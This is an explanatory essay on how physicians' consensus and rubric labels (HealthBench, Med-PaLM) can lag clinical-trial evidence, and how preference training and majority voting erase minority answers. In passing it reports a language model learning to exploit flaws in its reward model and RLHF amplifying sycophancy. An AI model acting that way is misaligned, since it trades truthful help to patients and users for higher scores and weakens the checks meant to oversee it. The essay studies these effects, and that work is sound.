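In 1992, Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and their colleagues published a study of how far expert advice on heart attack treatment could lag behind published evidence. *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, by Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers in the James Lind Library, recounts the work. Antman's team put the randomized trials of each treatment in order of publication and used cumulative meta-analysis, which pools the results again each time a new trial comes out. A diligent reader could have known whether the treatment worked in the year the pooled result became statistically significant. For comparison, the team recorded the advice given in 30 years of review articles and textbook chapters.

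Drugs that dissolve blood clots (thrombolytics) had the longest delay. Most of the experts did not recommend them, even for selected patients, until 13 years after pooling the trials could have shown that they worked. A companion paper, Lau, Antman and colleagues' *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992), finds that pooled trials could have shown this for the thrombolytic streptokinase by 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefit of thrombolytics as unproven, five years after a published systematic review had found that they prevented deaths.

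For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, the delay lasted 10 years, ending in 1986. But nobody published a pooled analysis during the first four, so six years is a fairer measure of how slowly the experts reacted.

Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not improve survival or might have shortened it. Pooled trials of type 1 antiarrhythmics, the class that includes encainide and flecainide, showed a significant increase in deaths. Trials also cast serious doubt on the safety of calcium channel blockers after a heart attack. Precautionary lidocaine, another type 1 drug, did not reduce early deaths. The odds of dying were about a third higher with it, although that could have been chance.

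Some of this delay looks worse in hindsight than it was. Pooling the results again after every new trial makes it more likely that one of the analyses will be significant by chance. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) describes the case of magnesium. By 1990, the pooled results of seven trials showed that it substantially reduced deaths after heart attacks, and in 1993 an updated analysis led to a call for doctors to start using it without further delay. Then a very large trial, ISIS-4, found no benefit. A cardiologist who wanted to wait for a large trial was right about magnesium in 1993, even though the same reasoning had been wrong for thrombolytics in 1980.

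The study also covers only one condition, in a period when finding all the trials of a treatment took weeks in a library. Searching is far easier now, so a 13-year lag would be surprising, although experts may still not accept the trials they find.

### Claims that outlived their refutation

In 1993 two large observational studies reported that people who took vitamin E had about 40% less heart disease. A randomized trial of 2,002 patients seemed to confirm this in 1996. But in January 2000 the much-cited HOPE trial found no benefit, and a pooled analysis in late 2004 linked high doses to slightly more deaths. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) tracked the claim in a sample of articles that cited either of the 1993 studies. Two readers independently judged whether each article favored vitamin E.

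| Year of the citing articles | Favorable | Equivocal | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2001 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2005 | 50% | 16% | 34% |

Later articles that cited the HOPE trial had about 20 times lower odds of favoring vitamin E than articles from 1997, but the odds were not clearly lower for later articles that didn't cite it. The odds were also about 12 times lower in general medical journals than in specialty journals. The most specialized rater may therefore not be the safest choice, since specialists may have built their own research on the claim.

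Some defenders said the trials had used synthetic vitamin E, started too late in the disease, or stopped too soon. One complained that nobody had controlled whether patients took the pills with a fatty meal. Tatsioni and colleagues allow that some of these objections may be valid, but they found nearly every possible objection somewhere in the literature, as you would expect if people were defending a belief regardless of the evidence.

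The results were similar for two other claims in 2006. Of 47 articles citing a study that said estrogen prevented dementia, 29 still favored the claim two years after a major trial had suggested the opposite, and about half of those 29 mentioned the trial. Of 16 articles on beta-carotene against cancer, 10 were favorable a decade after the contrary trials, and nine of those 10 didn't mention the trials.

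These percentages overstate how many experts still favored vitamin E. People who cite an old study are more likely than others to believe it, as Tatsioni and colleagues acknowledge, and some of the articles reported laboratory work with no advice for patients. When they looked at 29 articles from 2005 that cited HOPE, only 6 favored vitamin E, although another 11 took no clear position. Practice guidelines no longer recommended vitamin E. A developer collecting labels in 2005 would probably have got the right answer from guideline writers, but might not have from antioxidant researchers.

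### Early errors and late errors

We can call an expert's error early if it comes before the decisive evidence is published, and late if it comes after. Endorsing encainide in 1987 was an early error. So was dismissing steroids for sore throats in 2004, though a physician could cite a sound trial in support. Calling thrombolytics unproven in 1987 and recommending beta-carotene against cancer in 2006 were late errors.

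Consulting the literature can correct only late errors. A developer can give the labeler a current systematic review or have a second person search for later trials, and either should reveal the mistake. A search in 1987 would not have found the CAST results, though it could have shown that nobody had demonstrated a benefit. In 1993, the literature on magnesium could have led a careful reader into an early error.

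Nobody has counted how many wrong labels are late errors and how many are early ones. The thrombolytic and vitamin E cases show that late errors can be common on a particular question, and the evidence that panels often reread old studies suggests that they are common in guidelines too. A developer can start looking for late errors now, but finding early errors requires new trials, and the earlier estimate suggests that most wrong practices will never be tested in one.

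Age helps to separate the two. The longer an answer has gone without a review of its evidence, the more likely a later trial has contradicted it. In an editorial quoted by the American College of Cardiology, Paul Shekelle argued that guideline organizations should put more effort into keeping existing guidelines current. Until they do, a guideline's date is worth checking along with its grade. The table below combines date and grade. The order of the rows follows the cardiology revisions, but the split by age is a judgment, since none of these studies measured the effect of age alone.

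| What the answer rests on | Evidence reviewed in the past few years | No recent review |
|---|---|---|
| Several randomized trials | Lowest risk. Label as usual. | Fairly low risk. Look for a newer pooled analysis, and check that today's patients resemble those in the trials. |
| One trial, or observational data | Moderate risk, mainly of early error. Check what the study compared and what it measured. | High risk of late error. Look for a larger trial before labeling. |
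| Expert opinion | High risk of early error, unless the benefit is plain to see. | Highest risk, since either error is possible. Look for a first trial, and if there is none, treat the answer as untested. |

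## Checking what physicians' labels actually record

A label depends on what the rater was asked as well as what the rater knows. In 1987, a cardiologist could have doubted that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives and still correctly said that most colleagues believed it did. Google's researchers asked the clinicians who rated their Med-PaLM model about consensus. OpenAI instead had physicians write criteria for its HealthBench test. In the 2026 version, about 86% of the criteria on clinical matters match a passage in a guideline or similar document. With either method, physicians can agree without anyone having checked the trials.

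### Med-PaLM's question about consensus

Med-PaLM was an early attempt, in 2022 and 2023, to adapt a general language model (Flan-PaLM) to medicine. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tested it on 140 questions of the kind people type into search engines. One panel of clinicians wrote their own answers. A separate panel of nine clinicians, based in the US, the UK and India, rated all the answers without knowing where each came from, with only one clinician rating each answer.

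The raters looked for incorrect content, missing content and possible harm, among other things. They also answered the question "how does the answer relate to the consensus in the scientific and clinical community?", whose wording Kaul and Khurshid (2026) criticize in *Position*. By this measure, 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers agreed with the consensus, compared with 92.9% of the clinicians' answers and 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's.

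That was a sensible question to ask about a model that might invent dangerous advice. Raters thought 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could cause harm, compared with 5.9% of Med-PaLM's. But a model can't earn credit on this scale for being right before the profession is. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reflect a past consensus.

The wording of the labeling question would have mattered in 1987. About half of the cardiologists who answered the questionnaire before CAST did not give antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in the trial. Many of these cardiologists should still have picked Answer A, which recommended the drugs, if a developer had asked which answer better reflected current consensus, but some would probably have picked Answer B if asked which answer the evidence supported. The consensus question would therefore have produced more uniform labels than the profession's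 practice justified.

Google's team used these ratings to test a model they had already trained. A reward model trained on answers to the same question would predict what physicians think other physicians believe.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). The 262 physicians who helped build it had practiced in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties (National Law Review, *HealthBench*). In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) say that physicians and AI produced HealthBench's questions jointly, and that the questions are hypothetical rather than drawn from practice.

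For each conversation, physicians listed what a good answer should include and what it should avoid. They wrote more than 48,000 criteria, worth between −10 and +10 points each. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, breaks them down by subject:

| What the criterion is about | Share of criteria |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 33% |
| Awareness of context, such as asking for missing information | 16% |
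| Quality of communication | 8% |
| Following the user's instructions | 4% |

So about two-thirds of the criteria concern something other than whether the medical content is correct.

A grading model is given the conversation and checks whether the answer meets each criterion, one at a time. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score is the points earned, minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

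OpenAI also picked out 34 consensus criteria, which appear in 3,671 of the conversations. Physicians had to agree that a criterion suited a conversation before OpenAI applied it there. They did not have to agree on whether a particular answer met it, as Kaul and Khurshid point out, so "consensus" here means agreement about what to look for.

According to Inspect Evals, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored only 13% on the test. Those who could work from answers by OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%. Physicians probably write short replies, while long ones score better on a rubric that emphasizes completeness. The criteria seem to reflect what physicians want when they list everything an answer could contain, which differs from what they would write to a patient.

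### How far the physicians agreed

OpenAI had some of the physicians check answers against the consensus criteria, mainly to find out whether GPT-4.1 was an adequate substitute. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two raters, and the raters disagreed on 22.5% of them.

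Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians said "met" 77% of the time. Two people who gave that verdict at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35% of cases. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. These figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Few of the disagreements came from consistently harsh or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas also had three AI models classify the criteria. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, meaning that they reflected a view of what a good answer should do. That figure is uncertain because the models' individual estimates ranged from 71% to 91%.

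A separate group of labels recorded whether each conversation lacked information the user could have supplied, or raised a question with no settled medical answer. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty.

An unsettled medical question did not, by itself, make these raters disagree. This suggests that a developer who looked for poorly supported answers by checking for split votes would miss many of them. The result isn't conclusive, because two physicians can agree that an answer admits uncertainty while disagreeing about the treatment.

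### HealthBench Professional and the guidelines

In 2026 OpenAI published *HealthBench Professional*, a version of HealthBench built around work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. It covers three uses: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three physicians drafted and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI favored examples that were difficult for its best models. The test has 525 cases. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), its scoring adjusts for answer length, so padding should help less than before.

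The extra review probably removed careless and eccentric criteria. It may also have removed good ones that only one physician supported, because each criterion had to pass review by other physicians.

Kaul and Khurshid compared the test's 1,135 criteria with published guidelines and other authoritative documents. About 86% of the criteria that dealt with clinical facts or decisions matched a specific passage. But large studies of actual care find that physicians follow guidelines about 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that when experts are given an abstract grading task, they defer to the documents and leave out much of what they know from practice.

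The comparison has two weaknesses. Physicians depart from guidelines partly because they are busy, forgetful or out of date, and a rubric should not reproduce those lapses. A criterion may also match a guideline simply because both are right. Still, some departures are deliberate. Kaul and Khurshid cite a study in which physicians seemed to follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives.

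They also describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs. Her physician realized that diltiazem, one of her drugs, was causing the swelling, and that furosemide, the diuretic she took for it, was worsening her low potassium. The physician stopped the diltiazem and cut the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, recommended more furosemide and called its plan guideline-directed. This is a single case, but a guideline-based criterion such as "Increases the diuretic," which would be reasonable for most patients with heart failure and swollen legs, would have penalized the answer that helped her.

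A match with a guideline is also a poor indicator of how strong the evidence is, because 46% of the cardiology recommendations that Gomes and colleagues tallied were based on expert opinion. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes the original HealthBench for having no formal link to the evidence hierarchy, and proposes generating rubrics from graded guidelines instead.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A developer can use the same grading procedure to train a model, with the rubric's points taking the place of a reward model's score.

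Suppose a cardiologist in 1987 had written this rubric for the man with ten extra heartbeats an hour:

- 5 points for recommending a drug to suppress the extra beats
- 3 points for repeating the recording to check that the drug worked
- 4 points for listing symptoms that need urgent attention
- 3 points for plain language

If both answers list the symptoms and use plain language, Answer A scores 15 out of 15 and Answer B scores 7 out of 15, or 47%. Answer B loses points twice for the same disagreement, because only someone who prescribes the drug would check that it worked. A scrupulous cardiologist might add 4 points for saying that no trial has shown a survival benefit. Answer B would then rise to 58% and Answer A, if it omits this, would fall to 79%, which narrows the gap but leaves Answer A ahead.

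A mistaken criterion in a rubric can do more damage than a physician's mistaken choice between two answers. Other physicians' choices may offset that choice, but each conversation has only one rubric, and the grader applies it to every answer the model generates.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports that the medical model Med42-v2 was trained with direct preference optimization, which uses preferred and rejected answers to train the language model without a separate reward model. On the benchmark's HIV questions, Med42-v2 did no better than several general-purpose models. The comparison can't show whether preference training helped or hurt, because the models also differed in age, size and design.

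Developers publish much more about how they test models than about how they train them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning version scored 67.2% on HealthBench, against 32.0% for the older GPT-4o. Training on similar rubrics could have produced that gain, but so could better medical text or a more capable model overall. HealthBench scores are evidence of what OpenAI measures, but they don't show how GPT-5 was rewarded in training.

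Test material can also end up in the training data by accident. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that 49 did not address this risk.

Kaul and Khurshid surveyed the published descriptions of what medical models are trained on, which included web pages, exam questions, journal articles, guidelines and, for some models, patient records. None of the language models trained on records of treatments paired with what later happened to the patients. Only smaller models that process sequences of medical events instead of text did so. A language model can still learn about outcomes from published trials, but only for treatments that someone has studied and written up.

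### Twelve clinicians and a hundred real questions

In a comparison published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone tested three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) against two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first draft relied on exam questions and HealthBench. Peer reviewers objected to an "unavoidable epistemic circularity" between the tests and the models (quoted by Kucharski in *Benchmark bickering*), so the researchers added 100 real questions from physicians.

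Twelve physicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that they scored clinical correctness, completeness, clarity and safety. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, this stage produced 1,800 annotations, and the general models beat the clinical tools in all three stages.

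The physicians agreed very little on individual scores. The emergency physician John Lee discusses the figures in a blog post, hitdoc's *Medicine Doesn't Have a Ground Truth*. On the four-point scale, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, as with kappa. Lee describes agreement as becoming respectable only when the researchers reduced the scores to acceptable or unacceptable.

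A low alpha can exaggerate disagreement. If nearly every answer is good, raters have few chances to show that they can tell good from bad, and the correction for chance lowers alpha sharply. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians gave the same verdict on 92% to 95% of items, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Conversely, if the better result on acceptability is a simple percentage, it could be high merely because most answers were acceptable.

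Other studies suggest that the disagreement is partly about degree. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care, two clinicians gave identical scores on a six-point scale 48.7% of the time and came within one point 88.8% of the time. They gave identical scores for the use of jargon in 90% of cases but for the accuracy of the diagnosis in only 25%. Agreement on style varied, though, with identical scores for coherence in only 30% of cases.

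Feng and colleagues ran a similar contest, also in June 2026, and got the opposite ranking. They matched 149 physicians to questions in their own specialties and had them compare anonymous answers in pairs. OpenEvidence beat Gemini 3.1 Pro and newer versions of the other two general models on every quality they measured. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and, as Spichak notes, paid the physicians. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account. Raters who saw the same pair of answers agreed 74% to 77% of the time. Kappa was 0.09 for how easily a reader could verify the answer and between 0.23 and 0.38 for every other quality.

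In that study, every system's answers won on accuracy more often than they lost when they were longer than the competing answer. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but some raters may also have taken "more accurate" to mean "more thorough". Raters took a median of 127 seconds to submit a rating, enough time to read two answers and compare them with what they already knew, but hardly enough to look for a trial.

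### What a single criterion records

Some criteria have little to do with medicine. Kucharski reports that OpenEvidence complained that its score on one HealthBench question fell by 20% because its answer lacked a particular email header. The company had just lost the comparison and chose the example itself, but if its account is accurate, no clinical trial could overturn such a criterion.

Kaul and Khurshid take a more revealing criterion from HealthBench, "this answer contains no factually incorrect information". Two clinicians applied it to each of 5,105 answers. Both accepted 3,396, both found an error in 451, and they disagreed about the other 1,258 (25%). Corrected for chance, their agreement gives a kappa of about 0.26. Physicians in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) had the same kappa when judging whether a clinical error was present.

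GPT-4.1 graded leniently, accepting 246 (55%) of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found an error. A developer who had used it to reward accuracy during training would have rewarded those 246 answers.

The criterion asks for a fact, but a clinician with two minutes to spare can only supply a belief about one. What that belief rests on varies from statement to statement, and so does the chance that a trial will overturn it. The 1987 answers contain most of the possibilities:

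| What the rater judges | What the judgment rests on | Could a trial overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flecainide suppresses extra heartbeats | Direct measurement | In principle, but CAST's own recordings confirmed it |
| Suppressing them prevents sudden death | Professional belief, of the kind that guidelines adopt | Yes, and CAST did |
| The doctor should repeat the recording after starting the drug | Habit of practice | Yes, by showing that the treatment it monitors does harm |
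| No trial has shown that suppression saves lives | The state of the evidence on a given date | A trial could make it out of date, but it would still have been true in 1987 |
| The answer is in plain language | Style | No, though a study could test whether patients understand it |

Answer B would have passed the question about factual errors, since everything in it was true. Most cardiologists would have passed Answer A too, even if it had wrongly said outright that the drugs prevent sudden death. Asking about consensus, or awarding five points for prescribing a drug, would have counted directly against Answer B.

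## Working out what training does to a minority answer

Suppose again that 70 of 100 cardiologists in 1987 had preferred Answer A, which recommended the heart drugs, and 30 had preferred Answer B. If a model were trained on those votes, how often it gave Answer B would depend mostly on how hard the developer pushed it toward high scores. At one commonly used setting, it would give Answer B in about one reply in 4,800. A developer who kept only the majority's verdict would have discarded the 30 votes before training began.

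### From votes to scores

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, give it in this form, where *r* is the score of an answer:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

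Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of zero means that raters split evenly, and turning the formula around gives the gap for any other split:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

The gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, for a 70 to 30 vote, 2.20 for 90 to 10, and 0.04 for 51 to 49. Training reaches the right gap through small corrections. In the 70 to 30 case, while the reward model predicts less than 70% support for Answer A, the 70 votes for A raise the gap more than the 30 votes for the other answer lower it. At 70%, the two effects cancel.

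The gap would be 0.85 whether 30 of the 100 cardiologists firmly opposed the drugs or all 100 were wavering and chose Answer B three times in ten. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that finding such hidden groups of raters requires rankings of three or more answers rather than choices between two.

### From scores to answers

In the next stage the developer trains the language model to maximize

average score − β × distance from the reference model

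The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new model's answers. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of where this leads. Giving an answer slightly more probability raises the average score in proportion to *r*, but it also raises the penalty in proportion to β × (ln(new probability / old probability) + 1). At the best compromise, moving probability from one answer to another no longer helps, so the score minus the extra penalty must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives

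new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(*r* / β)

With only two possible answers, the odds of Answer A over Answer B are the reference model's odds multiplied by 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. If the reference model was equally likely to write either one, the results are:

| β | Power applied to 7/3 | Share of replies giving Answer A | Share giving Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 30% |
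| 0.5 | 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, training turns an 80 to 20 vote into a 99.9999% to 0.0001% split in the model's answers. They also show that direct preference optimization, which was used to train the medical model Med42-v2, has the same optimum.

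The direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size. These figures assume that training reaches its optimum, and many runs stop earlier. They also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a published β means little unless the developer also reports how the scores were scaled.

Some developers skip this stage and have the model write several answers, then show the user the one with the highest score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats this "best-of-N" selection as another way to shift a model toward high-scoring answers, with a larger N (the number of answers) producing a stronger shift. In the two-answer example, the user sees Answer B only if the model produces it on every attempt, which happens about 6% of the time with four attempts and 0.1% with ten. The size of the gap in scores makes no difference, so Answer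 B appears just as rarely after a 51 to 49 vote as after a 99 to 1 vote.

Real answers vary more than A and B do. A careful, well-written argument for leaving the heartbeats alone might outscore a clumsy recommendation of the drugs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* finds that the highest-scoring examples of each behavior matter as well as the averages. If the best-scoring argument against the drugs beat the best-scoring argument for them, hard training would favor the minority view.

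### Counting the votes before training

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard to ask several raters about each pair and train on the majority's choice. The data would then record the 100 cardiologists' votes as a single win for Answer A, whether the vote was 70 to 30 or 100 to 0.

When Answer A wins every recorded comparison, no finite gap in the Bradley-Terry formula fits best, because a larger gap always fits slightly better. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift toward predicted preferences of 100% as a common failure. In practice the developer stops training at some point. If the reward model predicted a 99% preference for Answer A by then, the gap would be 4.6, and Answer A would get 99% of the replies even at β = 1, the setting that otherwise reproduces the vote.

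Majority voting loses less of the minority answer when panels are smaller. Suppose the developer asks many similar questions and puts each to three cardiologists chosen at random. The majority would favor the drugs on 78% of the questions, compared with 84% for panels of five. Keeping every individual vote would preserve the 70 to 30 split without requiring more labels.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared the two approaches on four data sets of general requests. Reward models trained on majority choices had wider gaps than those trained on vote shares, and their predicted probabilities tended to be less accurate. For one data set, though, majority labels worsened the Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, from 0.236 to 0.295 on one benchmark but improved it from 0.209 to 0.194 on another. The difference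 was clearer when Fang and colleagues trained a small language model against the reward models' scores. With majority labels, the language model's quality soon deteriorated as it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem they did not report for vote shares.

### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the disappearance of minority views "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training. In their simplest example, there is no penalty and the model only maximizes the score. If 51% of raters prefer one answer, the model will give that answer every time.

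Adding the penalty prevents this but makes the result depend on the reference model's own probabilities. Even at β = 1, the trained model reproduces the vote only if the reference model was evenly split between the two answers. If the reference model never writes Answer B, no reward can make the trained model write it. Xiao and colleagues had the reference model write two answers to the same prompt and found that one was often vastly more likely than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes a text less probable.

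Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Xiao and colleagues emphasize the reference model, while Slocum and colleagues blame the form of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing the average score and argues that the penalty only counteracts it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that when the penalty is weak, the target of training is itself concentrated on few answers, so better optimization would not help. The formula above is consistent with all of these accounts. A strong penalty keeps the model near its starting point, a weak one moves it to the top-scoring answer, and the model reproduces the vote shares only in a special case.

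Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers. The best compromise between reward and bonus makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(*r*), which yields 70% and 30% in the example regardless of the reference model's probabilities. When they applied this directly, one of their two models produced gibberish, because the bonus also rewards putting probability on nonsense. They therefore kept the ordinary penalty for text that is very unlikely under the reference model and used the bonus for the rest.

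They tested this version on two small models with general chat data, measuring the mismatch between each trained model's preferences and its reward model's, where zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B the mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 at β = 1, and for OPT-1.3B it fell from 1.16 to 0.68 at β = 0.1. For Llama at β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, it fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. In the Llama test at β = 1, replies also more than doubled in length and a general measure of output variety fell. Because preference matching copies the reward model's preferences, it cannot restore votes that a majority count has already discarded.

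Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the vote only on questions that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion. That excludes the question about the heart drugs. A model that matched the vote would have recommended the drugs to seven patients in ten, chosen at random, and advised the other three against them. No cardiologist on either side would have wanted that.

Slocum and colleagues offer a more adjustable method that splits the penalty in two. One setting controls how closely the model follows the reference model, and the other controls how varied its answers are. In principle, the second setting can restore proportional shares. In their experiments, a compromise between proportional shares and standard training worked best, because quality declined when they increased variety too much.

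### Reward models on disputed pairs

The calculation so far assumes that the reward model learns the right gap for each pair. To find out whether real reward models do, Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public data sets of general requests. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

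Reward models scored these disputed pairs much like the agreed ones. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings on a five-point scale, separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. Keeping every vote in the training data made the reward models less confident in general. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the predicted preference for the favored answer fell from 79% to 67%. But keeping every vote did not enable the models to distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones.

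Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap could signal disagreement. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, every reward model that gave a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. Reward models that predicted a range of scores did better, with about 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but they were still far from dependable.

So the 70 to 30 example may overstate Answer B's share. If a reward model treated that pair like a pair experts agreed on and predicted 79% support for Answer A, Answer B's share at β = 0.5 would fall from 16% to 7%.

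In a newer test with far more raters, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025, *Artificial Hivemind*) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. The scores from six leading reward models tracked the average human rating less closely where the raters disagreed. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the most disputed answers made up 2% to 16% of the set (15 to 120 answers) and an average of conflicting ratings is harder for any model to predict. But the result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reward models handle disagreement badly.

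Combining reward models may help. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that a small group of reward models matched raters' vote shares better than any single model, and that adding more than about six brought little further gain.

A reward model that detected disagreement could still put the minority answer at a disadvantage, depending on how the developer used it. Fang and colleagues built one that estimates both an answer's average score and how much opinions of it vary. They got better results when they marked down answers with more varied opinions, but they measured those results with another reward model, which may simply have favored the answers most people prefer. In medicine, the same rule would penalize an answer for being controversial.

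None of these tests used physicians, and factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined. HealthBench did use physicians, but they split no more often on unsettled medical questions than on settled ones, and a reward model cannot learn about a dispute that does not appear in the votes.

### Careless raters and a mistaken guideline

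Collecting more votes works well against careless errors. Suppose three raters each judge a question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven such raters, the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

Hiring more raters does not correct an error they all share. If every rater follows the same guideline and the guideline is wrong on 10% of questions, the majority will be wrong on at least 10% of questions. The last column below combines the two problems, assuming two possible answers and raters who apply the guideline correctly 80% of the time.

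| Number of raters | Majority correct, unrelated mistakes only | Majority correct, guideline wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 81.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 85.4% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% |

Adding raters improves overall accuracy but makes the majority answer more likely to be wrong on questions where the guideline is wrong. On those questions, a rater can reach the right answer only by misapplying the guideline. One rater does this 20% of the time, but a majority of eleven does so only about 1% of the time.

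The judgments of different AI graders may not be independent either. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often gave very similar answers, even to requests for creative writing.

In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of training with unreliable rewards, a model trained without a penalty for leaving the reference model eventually gives all right answers if the reward signal is better than chance and all wrong answers if it is worse. The penalty stops the model somewhere in between, but when the signal is worse than chance, that point can move arbitrarily close to all wrong as the penalty's weight, β, shrinks. Labels could be 90% correct overall and still be worse than chance on the questions where most raters share a mistake.

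Some methods try to improve on a simple majority by giving more weight to reliable raters. When nobody knows the right answers, these methods estimate reliability from how often a rater agrees with the others. This works well against carelessness, since a rater who guesses will often disagree with everyone else, but it fails when the others share an error.

Suppose three cardiologists label 100 questions. Two follow the guideline every time and are wrong on the same 10 questions. The third has read the trials and is right on all 100. She agrees with the majority on 90 questions, so the method estimates that she is 90% accurate. The other two always agree with the majority, and the method might cap their estimated accuracy at 99%. If it then combines the votes as though their mistakes were independent, it assigns 99.9% confidence to the wrong answer on each of the 10 disputed questions. An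 unweighted count would have shown that one of the three disagreed.

Leaving disputed pairs out of the data can also produce a reward model that favors one side. The public version of HelpSteer2 excludes examples with high disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a set of reward models, gives a practical reason to avoid conflicting preferences, since mixing them led early reward models to pick up irrelevant patterns such as text formatting. But a reward model will still score the kinds of answers that the developer left out, so one trained on the remaining pairs from 1987 could favor Answer A without being trained on any votes about it.

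### When the minority answer can survive

Raters might prefer an answer that explains the dispute. Answer C, for example, could state that many cardiologists would prescribe the drugs, that no trial has shown they save lives, and that they can make the rhythm worse. If 60% of raters preferred Answer C to Answer A, and the reference model was equally likely to write either, then at β = 0.1 the trained model would write Answer C about 58 times as often as Answer A. The amplification that nearly eliminates Answer B would favor an honest account of the disagreement just as strongly.

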